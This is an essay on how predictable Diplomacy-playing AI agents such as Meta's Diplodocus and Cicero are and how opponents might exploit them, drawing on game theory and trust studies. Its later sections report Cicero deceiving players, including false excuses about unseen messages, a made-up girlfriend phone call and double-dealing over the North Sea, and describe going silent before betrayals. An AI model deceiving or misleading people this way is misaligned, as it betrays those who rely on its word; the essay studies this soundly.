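Later agents have mostly kept this approach. According to the 2025 paper on *DipLLM*, a language model fine-tuned for no-press Diplomacy, recent advances in the game still relied mainly on equilibrium search. In full-press Diplomacy, where players can talk, an agent can also use what they say. Meta AI (2022) describes how its agent Cicero first predicts everyone's moves from the board and the current conversation, then refines the prediction by planning, so a promise can affect what Cicero expects.

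Diplodocus's networks take the year as input, so the agent may also have a switching trigger that depends on the date. It trained with the tournament's random end dates, which start in 1909. The leader in the scoring example can gain 6.8 points by seizing an ally's centre. In Fall 1903 the ally will have time to hit back, but in Fall 1908 there is a 20% chance that the game ends first. That chance alone makes the stab worth 1.4 points on average, so the stab is worthwhile unless it leaves the leader at least 1.7 points worse off, on average, in the games that continue. By Fall 1912, the chance is 40% and this threshold rises to 4.5 points.

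If the value network has learned this, an ally of Diplodocus should expect more stabs from Fall 1908 onwards and could start guarding its border then. One could easily check this by counting how often the agent attacked its allies in each year of the 100 games that the two versions played against humans.

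## When does being predictable make an agent exploitable?

Other players may be able to predict an agent's actions, its triggers or its motives, and these predictions are useful for different things. For example, an ally that expects Diplodocus may turn on it from Fall 1908 onward can start guarding its border then, without knowing any of the orders Diplodocus will write.

An action is predictable if others can forecast what the agent will do this turn. A trigger is predictable if they can forecast what will make the agent change course. A motive is predictable if they know what the agent is trying to gain and can work out roughly how it will respond in situations they haven't seen it face.

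In the Belgian border example, if England knows that France will move into Belgium this Fall, it can turn back and block the move, but it has to guess again next year. If England knows that France attacks whenever Belgium is empty, it can plan years ahead and decide each turn whether to leave a guard. If England only knows that France wants the largest possible share of the final score, it can't predict when France will attack, but it knows what sort of offer might keep France friendly.

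Expert 1 called Diplodocus-Low predictable "in what motivates it to change alliances", which could mean its motive for switching or what triggers a switch. The motive is public because Meta's researchers published the score the agent maximises, but the triggers are harder to know because a partner can't see the agent's estimates.

### Matching pennies

In one kind of game, an agent can publish its whole policy and lose nothing. Matching pennies is the simplest example. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins a penny from the second if the sides match and loses one to the second if they differ.

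Suppose the agent is the second player and shows heads 60% of the time. An opponent who knows this can show heads every round and gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 pennies a round on average. If the agent shows heads exactly half the time, the opponent gains nothing on average, whatever it does, as long as the agent keeps each toss secret.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give the general result, the minimax theorem. It covers every finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

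max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = V

Here x and y are the two players' policies, A is the table of payoffs to the first player, and V is the value of the game. On the left, the first player picks a policy and the second responds knowing it, while on the right the second player picks first. The two sides are equal, so a player who has chosen an optimal policy loses nothing if the other player learns it.

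This safe policy doesn't take advantage of anyone either. Someone who tosses a fair coin wins nothing on average, even against an opponent who always shows heads. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about rock-paper-scissors, where the best response to a player who always plays rock is to always play paper.

### A third player

In Diplomacy, too, one player's gain is a loss to others, since the seven scores always add up to 100%. But the minimax theorem has no general version for games with more than two players, because the other players can work together.

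Hughes and colleagues use a three-player game called Matching, in which each player picks heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others each get half the prize. If all three choose the same, they split it equally.

If all three toss fair coins, each gets a third of the prize on average, and none can gain by changing its policy alone. Now suppose two of them agree to always match each other. The third player, still tossing a fair coin, matches them half the time and gets a third of the prize when it does. Its average share therefore falls by half, to a sixth, even though its policy was part of an equilibrium.

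If the third player always shows heads, the other two can both show tails every time, and it gets nothing. In this game, the third player loses a sixth of the prize because of the alliance and another sixth because it is predictable.

The alliance has a difficulty of its own, though. These are the payoffs to the two allies, A and B, when the third player always shows heads:

| | B shows tails | B shows heads |
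|---|---|---|
| A shows tails | A ½, B ½ | A 0, B ½ |
| A shows heads | A ½, B 0 | A ⅓, B ⅓ |

A does best by showing tails if B does too, but A gets nothing if it shows tails and B shows heads. To join the alliance, A has to make itself vulnerable to B, which is trust in the sense defined earlier. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma, in which two players would gain by cooperating, given what the other players are doing, but greed or fear gives each a reason not to.

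Such dilemmas are common in small games. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions each, and tried 11 fixed policies for the third player, ranging from always playing one action to always playing the other. In 54% of the games, at least one policy created an alliance dilemma for the other two players. The dilemmas were more common when the third player's policy was closer to deterministic.

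A predictable player gives the others a reason to combine against it, but they also have to trust each other. In Matching, programs that learned independently failed to combine. From almost any starting point, they both drifted towards heads, and the predictable player kept its third of the prize.

In Gifting, another of their games, predictability brought an ally instead. Three players each start with five chips and on each turn must either give one away or discard it. Whoever ends with the most chips wins, and players who tie share the prize. Three learning programs all learned to discard everything, so they drew. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one of them with a bot that copied how one of the remaining programs treated it. That program learned to give the bot chips, because the bot reliably gave chips back, and the two of them shut out the third player. Programs that could sign binding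 contracts learned to form such alliances without a bot. Diplomacy has no binding contracts, so a player can offer others only its own predictable behavior.

### One stab and what follows it

Suppose that an agent gains 4 points once by stabbing an ally, and that the ally then fights back, so the agent loses 3 points in each of the n remaining turns. The agent comes out ahead only if 4 is greater than 3n, so only if it stabs on the last turn or the one before it.

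If nobody knows when the game will end, the expected number of turns left replaces n. If the game has a 20% chance of ending before each new turn, the expected number is four, and the stabber loses 12 points on average when the victim fights back. At 40%, the average loss is 4.5 points, still more than the stab gains. The stab produces a net gain on average only when the chance of ending exceeds three in seven, or about 43%.

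Now compare agents that differ only in how long they fight back, with ten turns left after the stab:

| How long the agent fights back | Net result of one stab |
|---|---|
| not at all: it resumes the alliance next turn | +4 |
| one turn | +1 |
| two turns | −2 |
| until the end | −26 |

All four agents are equally predictable, since a partner who knew their policies could predict what each would do on every remaining turn, but only the first two are exploitable. A partner can stab the agent that resumes the alliance next turn, collect 4 points, and do it again. The agent that fights until the end is safe because the partner can predict that it will keep fighting. A partner who wrongly expected to get away with a stab might try one, leaving both worse off.

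Diplodocus is hard to place in this table. It remembers only one turn, so it can't keep punishing a neighbour for an old stab, but it may still retake a lost centre because doing so scores well. To exploit it, a neighbour would have to find stabs that leave Diplodocus no profitable way to hit back.

### A trigger that the partner knows

Suppose an agent attacks its partner whenever three of the partner's centres are unguarded. Each unguarded centre frees a unit that earns the partner 1 point a turn elsewhere, and the partner loses 4 points in each attack.

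A partner who knows what triggers the agent's attack leaves two centres open and gains 2 points a turn. The agent loses nothing, because it would not have attacked over two open centres anyway.

Now suppose the partner knows only that the trigger is one, two or three open centres, with equal chance:

| Centres left open | Gain from freed units | Chance of an attack | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
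| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | ⅓ | −0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | ⅔ | −0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

When the agent hides its trigger, the partner does best to guard everything. This lowers the partner's score by 2 points a turn without helping the agent. It may even hurt the agent, since a partner whose units are all at home can't support the agent's attacks.

A fixed trigger is also hard to keep hidden. If the partner leaves one centre open for a turn and the agent doesn't attack, the partner knows that the trigger is two or three and can safely leave one open from then on. The partner loses a third of a point on average in the first turn of this test, but recovers this by the second if an attack leads to no further fighting. The trigger would stay hard to discover only if the agent drew a new one at random every turn.

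A known trigger is less harmless in Diplomacy than in this example for two reasons. First, the partner's gain has to come from another player. In the earlier scoring example, four players had 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres. If the player with 10 uses its freed units to take a centre from the player with 8, its score rises from 30.9% to 36.7%. The leader's score falls from 44.4% to 43.6%, even though it lost no centre. That is still a far smaller loss than a war with its neighbour would cause.

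A partner can also set off a trigger on purpose. It might leave three centres open while keeping units close enough to return in time. The agent's attack then fails, and the units that made it are away from home. The trigger is exploitable because the partner can use it to provoke a move that hurts the agent more than it hurts the partner. Unlike a simple rule about open borders, Diplodocus has some protection, because its search allows for the chance that the partner will turn back.

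### Why tit for tat gains from being recognised

The best-known case for being predictable comes from *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984). Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. In each round, each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, so defecting earns more in a single round whatever the other player does.

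Tit for tat, the simplest program, won both of Axelrod's tournaments, the second against 62 other rules. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Anyone who recognises tit for tat can predict every move it will make, so the question is what they can do with that. The table gives the total score of someone playing against it, depending on how much the next round counts compared with the current one:

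| Policy against tit for tat | Next round counts 90% | Next round counts 30% |
|---|---|---|
| always cooperate | 30 | 4.3 |
| always defect | 14 | 5.4 |
| alternate between the two | 26.3 | 5.5 |

When the future matters, the best response to tit for tat is to cooperate, which also benefits the player using it. Axelrod lists three conditions for this benefit: other players must have reason to expect that they might meet tit for tat, be able to recognise it, and then see that they can't exploit it. The right-hand column shows the exception, where the players will probably not meet again and knowing that the other plays tit for tat is a reason to defect.

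Tit for two tats is about as easy to predict as tit for tat but more forgiving, since it defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod calculated that it would have won the first tournament, but in the second it did less well than tit for tat, finishing 24th. One of its opponents there was TESTER, a program that defects once to check whether the other program retaliates. If the other program doesn't, TESTER goes on to defect every other round. Against tit for two tats, it then averages 4 points a round, while tit for two tats averages 1.5. TESTER finished 46th because most of the other programs retaliated.

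Rules that opponents couldn't read did badly for a different reason. Axelrod found that some programs were so complicated that they looked random. An opponent gains nothing by cooperating with a player who doesn't seem to respond, so it defects. Axelrod contrasts this with chess, where keeping the other player guessing helps because you gain from every mistake they make.

Programs that tried to calculate the best reply to the other player often failed too, because they assumed their own moves wouldn't affect the other player's. Language models can make the same mistake. In one reasoning trace in *SODE* (2026), Qwen3 estimates in round 14 that its opponent cooperates half the time. It calculates that defecting is worth 3 points and cooperating 1.5, so it defects, ignoring how this will affect the opponent's later moves.

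*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) shows that agents that predict only each other's next action, and respond to that, end up near an equilibrium of the game played once. In the prisoner's dilemma, both defect. Agents that infer each other's whole strategy, including what triggers a change in action, and plan ahead can reach an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may include lasting cooperation. The proof does not cover games like rock-paper-scissors, where no pair of fixed actions is stable.

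*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes that tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. If two players both use it and one defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points instead of 3. This weakness matters in no-press Diplomacy, where an ally who guesses the wrong move and writes a useless support order can look like an ally who has stopped helping.

### Extortion

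Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player can choose a fixed policy that forces the two scores into an unequal relation, whatever the other player does. This disproved what tit for tat had suggested for almost thirty years, that a player who responds to the other's moves in a fixed way would end up sharing the gains equally.

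One of their policies depends only on the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| only the partner cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| both defected | 0 |

Under this policy, the extortioner's long-run gain above the 1 point for mutual defection is always three times the partner's. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and scores 3.73 a round, while the partner scores 1.91. If the partner always defects, both get about 1. As the partner moves towards full cooperation, its score rises, and the extortioner's rises three times as much. A longer memory would not help the partner. Tit for tat belongs to the same family of policies, with a factor of one instead of three.

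The extortioner follows a fixed, simple policy and loses nothing if the partner learns it. The partner is vulnerable if it predictably adjusts its play to raise its own score, because the extortioner can then set terms just good enough for it to accept. Press and Dyson point out that a partner who understands this can refuse, taking a lower score in the hope that the extortioner will offer a fairer split. But refusing achieves nothing against an extortioner who never changes policy.

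People often refuse to cooperate with an extortioner, even when refusing costs them money. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a program, without telling them their opponent was a program. Half played against extortioners and half against generous programs, which in theory never outscore their partner. The extortioners earned more than the people they played. But people cooperated with them in only 34.2% of rounds, compared with 67.7% for the generous programs, so the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. Cooperating 10% less with a strong extortioner cost a person about 1.1 cents a round and cost the extortioner 2.9 cents.

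By contrast, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a later experiment in which extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortioners earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. One plausible reason is that people see little point in punishing a machine they think can't learn. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports that people also try to extort each other. They succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium, and in other games the attempt destroys cooperation.

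This may be the most serious way to exploit an agent like Diplodocus, which takes whatever scores slightly better and has no separate rule for turning down a poor deal to get a better one later. An ally who could estimate Diplodocus's values might keep most of the centres the two conquer together and leave Diplodocus only slightly better off than if it switched. But the estimates would have to be very good, and the ally would have competitors, unlike an extortioner in a two-player game. Any of the other five players could offer Diplodocus better terms for switching, so the ally would have to keep matching the best offer.

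### Steering an agent that learns

If an agent learns from its games, opponents can also exploit it by choosing what it learns. Much of the theory concerns no-regret learners. Regret is how much more a learner would have earned by always playing the best single action against the same moves by the other player. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Diplodocus's search descends from Hedge, an algorithm that can guarantee this.

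Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked what someone can earn by playing against such a learner and knowing what it is. Their yardstick is the Stackelberg value, which is the most that a player could earn by announcing a policy and letting the other choose the best response to it. They give a game in which a manipulator can do much better. The manipulator picks a row, the learner picks a column, and the manipulator's payoff comes first:

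| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, +1 | +2, 0 |

A manipulator that announces a policy can get a payoff of at most 0. Its best policy is to play Top and Bottom half the time each, and the learner can respond by playing Right.

Suppose instead that they play 1,000 rounds and the manipulator plays Top for the first 500. The learner finds that Left is slightly better than anything else and settles on it, and both earn almost nothing. Then the manipulator switches to Bottom. Left now loses a point a round, so the learner soon gives it up. The best reply would be Middle, but Middle would have lost 500 points in the first half, and it needs the whole second half to catch up with Right, which has a total of zero. So the learner plays Right for nearly 500 rounds, and the manipulator earns 2 points in each of them, or about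 1 a round over the whole game.

The learner ends with almost no regret, since no single column would have earned more than about 0 over the 1,000 rounds. Whether the manipulator exploited the learner depends on what we compare the learner's score with. The learner earned about 0, the same as it would have against the announced policy. But if it had noticed the switch and moved to Middle, it would have earned almost 500 points.

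Deng and colleagues also identify three cases in which this kind of steering brings no significant gain over a long game. In the first, the game has two players and the payoffs always add up to the same amount, so the minimax theorem protects the learner. In the second, the learner has only two actions. In the third, the learner has a stronger guarantee, called no swap regret, which is based on taking the rounds in which it played each action separately and comparing its results with those of the best alternative. In the example, this comparison would show that Middle was better than Right in the rounds when the learner played Right.

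Later work suggests that the best way to steer a learner is often too hard to compute. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come close to the best plan against a broad class of learners, including Hedge, even if the manipulator knows the learner's rule exactly. But this result concerns the hardest games, and a manipulator may not need the best plan. The plan in the example above is very simple. Learners can also defend themselves. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes a learner that accepts limited regret in order to act against an opponent who is still exploring how the learner responds.

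Programs can also learn to steer their opponents, which researchers call opponent shaping. An ordinary learning program treats the other player's policy as fixed while improving its own. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses two programs that do not make this assumption. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) models how its own moves will change what the opponent learns. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) learns to influence the opponent without such a model, and it discovered extortion without being taught it.

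Human players could not steer Diplodocus in the same way, even though its search is related to Hedge. The manipulator in Deng and colleagues' game changes the learner's running totals, which come from rounds the two have actually played. Diplodocus's search runs all its rounds within one turn, without any human taking part, and starts the next turn with new totals, so a neighbour cannot use five years of good behaviour to build up totals that it later exploits.

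A neighbour can change only the position on the board and the latest orders. To steer Diplodocus, a player would have to learn which positions lead it to support a neighbour and which lead it to attack, and then bring those positions about. A player who met the agent often enough could try to learn this by watching it. If Meta had kept training the networks on the agent's games against people, those people could also have influenced what it learned from one game to the next, and Deng and colleagues' result would be a more direct warning.

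## How do human players work out whom to trust?

People who play no-press Diplomacy learn about each other by watching orders, as they would with the AI agent Diplodocus. vDiplomacy, a site for online play, suggests showing friendly intentions through support orders or by leaving a neighbour alone. Players can easily miss an offer of support because the site draws failed support orders only on its large map.

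### What a friendly order costs

A signal is useful if a player who plans to attack would be less willing to send it than one who plans to cooperate. That depends mostly on what the player gives up by sending it.

The signal that requires the least sacrifice is a support order for a unit that nobody is attacking. The supporting unit stays put for one turn, which gives up nothing if it had no better move, and it can attack the same neighbour on the next turn. Supporting an attack is a bigger sacrifice because the neighbour gains ground if the attack succeeds. It also shows that the supporter guessed the neighbour's move correctly. When two players match each other's moves for several turns, each has given up turns they could have used for themselves.

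New units are a longer commitment. In winter, a player who controls more centres than they have units can build armies or fleets. Armies can't enter the sea and fleets can't go inland, so the choice limits for years whom the player can attack. Two of Austria's three home centres, Vienna and Budapest, are inland, so if Italy builds two fleets, neither can ever take them.

A player who leaves a border empty loses nothing if the neighbour is friendly and a great deal if he isn't. Leaving it empty therefore shows how much the player trusts the neighbour and tests whether he deserves that trust. When England leaves Belgium empty and France does not take it, England learns something about France that no French support order could have shown.

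Suppose Austria thinks Italy is equally likely to want an alliance or to be planning an attack. The table shows how three signals should change that estimate. The percentages in the middle two columns are invented, and the last column follows from them by Bayes' rule.

| What Italy does | Chance of this if Italy wants an alliance | Chance of this if Italy plans to attack | Austria's new estimate that Italy wants an alliance |
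|---|---|---|---|
| supports an Austrian unit that nobody is attacking | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| builds two fleets | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| supports all its neighbours, whatever it intends | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, Austria learns nothing because it would have seen the same orders either way. Expert 1 made this complaint about BRBot, which sent friendly signals to every country.

Messages make it easier to seek alliances with everyone at once. In a full-press game, Italy can privately promise friendship to all six other players, and none of them knows what the rest have heard. But orders are public, so if Italy supports an Austrian unit, Turkey sees it too and may start to worry about a joint attack.

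Alliances that rest on such signals seem looser. In *Gunboat Strategies*, a webDiplomacy forum thread started by YanksFan47 (2018), one player reports making and breaking alliances more often in no-press games, and thinks this is mainly because real ones are harder to form.

### Two fleets from Italy, more from Germany

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's full-press agent Cicero, also played against Diplodocus and described two of its habits to Dharna and colleagues.

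In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre, which no-press players often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units where the support had no tactical use. He took this as an offer to work together, but when he began to cooperate and left himself a little open, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

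Sending these signals meant giving up a fair amount, and they still misled him. A sacrifice deters deceivers only if it is larger than what they gain from the deception, and having two fleets in the wrong place is a small loss compared with the gain from a crippling attack. Italy also starts the game with two armies, which can move inland whatever it builds later.

Diplodocus may not have planned the betrayal from the start. Friendly orders may have scored best until Austria left an opening. Zijlstra would have lost the same centres either way, but the lesson for his next game would differ. A planned deception could take many forms, but if the agent attacks whenever a border opens, he could learn what triggers the switch.

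One game isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but other players had similar experiences. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a video commentary by a high-level player who watched "player after player" suffer after siding with Diplodocus.

In Zijlstra's other account, Diplodocus played Germany. Germany normally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets in the early game and sent them towards Scandinavia. Fleets do little to defend Germany, so the plan depended on France not attacking the weak western border. Most French players let the chance to attack pass because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them.

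Here the fleets worked as a commitment because France could see that Germany would have trouble attacking it by land, which made peace safer for France. Zijlstra calls the opening a strong pitch for the agent's preferred alliance and says it got very good results.

It also looks like a habit that an informed opponent could exploit. A French player who recognised Diplodocus would know in advance when Germany's western border would be weakest. The good results don't rule this out, because few opponents knew who they were facing. But a French player who did know might still prefer a harmless neighbour to a war.

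Zijlstra says that people learn with experience to avoid such openings. They hang back, find out who seems friendliest, and then commit. He suspects that experienced players, himself included, could raise their average score by copying Diplodocus, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Dharna and colleagues see this as a general difference between agents trained on rewards, which aim for the best average result, and people, who give extra weight to the worst case. If so, people who judge Diplodocus by how far they would go for an alliance will underestimate how far it will go.

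Judging the agent by human standards can mislead players in other ways too. Two fleets meant little in Italy's case but a great deal in Germany's, because the countries differed in how much each could gain by turning on the neighbour it had reassured. A player who looked only at the builds would have missed this difference.

### What betrayers write

In full-press games, players can also study each other's messages. Niculae and colleagues tested whether these messages could be used to predict a betrayal. They looked for friendships that lasted at least three seasons and ended in at least two hostile acts, and matched each with a friendship of similar length, at a similar stage of the game, that never ended in betrayal. They then compared the messages each pair exchanged before its last friendly act, when the victim still believed in the alliance.

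Players who went on to betray an ally wrote more positive messages than players in lasting friendships. They also used fewer planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims. As the betrayal approached, the betrayers became less polite, while the victims became more polite and made more requests.

These differences are real but small. A program that used them could tell doomed friendships from lasting ones 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. The researchers also tried to identify the season just before the last friendly act. Such seasons made up 14% of the total. Their program had an F-score of 0.31. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged seasons that are correct with the share of real cases that are flagged. Flagging every season would have scored about 0.25.

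Niculae and colleagues report that victims predicted betrayal no better than chance, but this follows from how the researchers chose their cases. A player who expected the betrayal and stopped helping would not be counted as a victim, so the study can't show how often people foresee betrayal.

An advantage of five percentage points over guessing does little to help an English player decide whether to leave Belgium empty. The record of what two players have done to each other is at least as useful. Niculae and colleagues found that longer friendships were safer, and that a conflict two seasons old had only a 7% chance of ending in peace. Their games had messages, unlike Zijlstra's, but the 7% figure suggests how unusual it was for Diplodocus to invade a home centre and then win the owner back.

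For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues collected about 17,000 messages from players. Each sender marked whether a message was a lie, and each recipient marked whether it seemed to be one. The players were poor at spotting lies, and a program that used the conversation and the balance of power on the board did nearly as well as they did.

Wongkamjan and colleagues later used the same method in 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero. In 2,276 messages between humans, the senders admitted to 45 lies. The recipients suspected 162 messages and were right about five. Picking that many at random would have caught about three lies. People who judge their allies well in this game probably compare what an ally promised with what he then ordered.

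### Cicero's silences

Cicero should be easy to check in this way, because its messages come from its plans. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that predicts what every player will do this turn and chooses Cicero's own orders. The planner also picks orders for the player Cicero is writing to, choosing those that would help Cicero most among the ones that player might plausibly accept. A language model then writes candidate messages that fit both sets of orders.

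Several filters check Cicero's candidate messages. One removes most of the nonsense, and another removes messages that don't fit the plan. A third estimates how the other players would react to each message and drops it if their reaction would make Cicero's intended orders less valuable.

This third filter causes a problem when Cicero is about to attack the player it is talking to. Any message that matches the plan would warn the victim, so the filter rejects every candidate and Cicero sends nothing. Zijlstra often saw Cicero stop writing to a player once it had decided to stab them or do something else they would dislike. It also sometimes went quiet when an ally turned down its proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero.

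A human planning a stab would usually keep chatting. Silence also stands out more from Cicero because it normally talks so much. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages on average and each person about 107. So a partner who knew how Cicero worked could treat a sudden silence as a reason to guard the border. The warning would sometimes be false, since the other filters can also reject every candidate message. But silence would probably be a better sign of a stab than anything Niculae and colleagues found in human messages.

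If Cicero still planned to work with the player it had annoyed, it often opened the next turn by apologising and saying it had not seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this from human games, where people write such things after a silence. The player often accepted the excuse and went on cooperating, with Cicero now in a much better position. The excuse failed when Cicero used it repeatedly with the same player.

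### Picking out the bot

Cicero first played humans in 2022, in 40 online league games against a total of 82 people. The site hid usernames during play, and nobody told the players that a particular game included an AI. None of them wrote during a game that they suspected an AI was playing, although one voiced that suspicion afterwards.

Meta kept this secret partly so that people would not single out the bot, as in the Diplodocus tournament. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) reports that some players in earlier no-press experiments had tried to identify the agent to attack it, but often couldn't.

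Wongkamjan and colleagues told their players that there were bots in the game and asked them to guess which players were bots. The average F-score for these guesses rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and those who had played against it before did better. The researchers conclude that people can identify Cicero reliably, though not perfectly.

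That conclusion is probably too strong. About two thirds of each person's fellow players were copies of Cicero. If the F-score measures how well people picked out Cicero, someone who called everybody a bot would have scored about 0.8. The gap between new and returning players is better evidence that people learned something. In the survey after the games, only 29% of answers agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs".

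The same study compared how people and Cicero dealt with each other. Before each turn's talks, the players entered the orders they were planning. The researchers counted persuasion as successful if a player then followed someone's suggestion to do something else, and a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move but did not order it.

| | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans | Humans to Cicero |
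|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that the recipient suspected were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% | not measured |
| Messages that the sender marked as lies | not measured | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% |

The second row differs from the paper's figures, which are 0.6% for lies to humans and 3.7% for lies to Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided both counts by all the messages humans sent. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other, so the table divides each count by the number of messages sent to that kind of recipient. By this measure, people lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often as to each other, rather than six times.

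People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, even though it broke commitments about half as often as they did. The figures for broken commitments are rough, because only about half of the cases that the detection program flagged were real, and it missed more general promises, such as an agreement to form an alliance. The rates are also per message, and many messages contain no promise to break. Even so, there is no evidence in these figures that Cicero broke its word about particular moves more often than people did. People knew there were bots in the game, which may have made them suspicious of anyone who seemed like one.

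Wongkamjan and colleagues think that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge. If so, these players were trying to exploit something they found predictable about the agent. The players may have been partly right about Cicero. Its planner considered messages only for their effect on the current turn's orders, though its predictions did draw on earlier conversations with each player. The lies did not win the players many games. Cicero won 20 of the 24, but about four of the seven players in each game were copies of it, which makes the result less impressive.

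### Was Cicero honest?

Meta presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. Its AI division's web page about the agent includes a video called "Using honesty as a tactic", and Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, the designers chose honesty because it is more common and more useful among strong players, whose long-term plans depend on alliances.

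Another, more practical reason was that Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt its chances of cooperation later, according to Adam Lerer, one of the researchers, quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. An agent that can't judge this will probably lie too often.

Cicero's team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero might discuss one move and later choose another, but did not lie in order to mislead. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who worked on the project, added that it only ever "lied" by accident.

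Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reject this account. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, so it does not matter whether the program intends to deceive. They give four main examples:

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved in there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it.
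- As France again, it agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of troops, and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked where it had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

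A change of mind could explain the second and third examples. Park and colleagues argue that it can't explain the first, because Cicero had arranged the attack with Germany before it reassured England.

Cicero's design suggests an explanation that neither side gives. The planner chose orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitates human players filled in the later turns of the "plan". The language model could therefore promise something a human might do next year, such as defending England if someone invades, but nothing tied that promise to what the planner would choose when the time came. This may have happened in the first example, but the published messages don't show whether it did.

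Meta's claim therefore covers only this turn's orders, at the moment when Cicero sends the message. *We Need to Talk About Cicero* similarly objects that Meta never made clear how long Cicero's actions had to stay consistent with its words. The claim does not cover what Cicero said about the girlfriend and the unseen messages, because the filters compared messages with planned moves and did not check whether Cicero's statements about itself were true.

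An agent can also mislead a partner without sending a false message, by telling the truth when that helps the agent and staying silent otherwise. Brown and colleagues write that the filters select messages partly for their influence on what the partner will do.

Park and colleagues picked their examples from game records, so the examples show that Cicero deceived people but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often, but their program checked individual moves and went back only as far as the previous message, so it would have missed much of the double-dealing over the North Sea. The two studies are consistent if Cicero was fairly reliable about its next orders and unreliable about its alliances.

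Cicero updated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest version, so something it wrote early in a turn might no longer hold when the turn ended. An English player who was unsure of Cicero could ask it to confirm its orders just before the deadline. A clear answer would be good evidence of what Cicero was about to do. If it didn't answer, the player would have a reason to turn back and guard Belgium.

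### Meeting the same partner again

Few people in the 2022 league could have worked this out, because they did not know that they were playing Cicero or which of their earlier opponents it had been. This made it hard to connect excuses about unseen messages across games. Suppose nine players in ten are honest, and a manipulative player is five times as likely as an honest one to send this excuse on any given turn. After the first excuse, the ally should still think the partner is 64% likely to be honest. After the second, that falls to 26%. If the next game is anonymous, the estimate returns to 90%. Cicero could therefore have used the excuse once on each of its 82 opponents, and each would still have been fairly trusting.

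Repeated meetings also help people find out what triggers a switch. Diplodocus, playing Italy, attacked Zijlstra after he had left himself open. He could not tell from that game alone whether the opening caused the attack or Italy would have attacked that year anyway. To find out, he would have to play more games as its neighbour, sometimes leaving the border open and sometimes guarding it. A player rarely gets a second chance to test this within a single game, because he may lose half his centres in the first attack.

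Players also have more to lose by lying if they expect to meet again. The Meta team wrote on Reddit that the best players lie very rarely because lying destroys the trust they have built. In an anonymous game that loss lasts only until the game ends, but between regular opponents it carries over, so a friendly signal from a player with a good reputation to protect is better evidence than the same signal from a stranger. Neither Diplodocus nor Cicero could benefit from reputations carrying over between games in Meta's tests, and neither planned beyond the current game.

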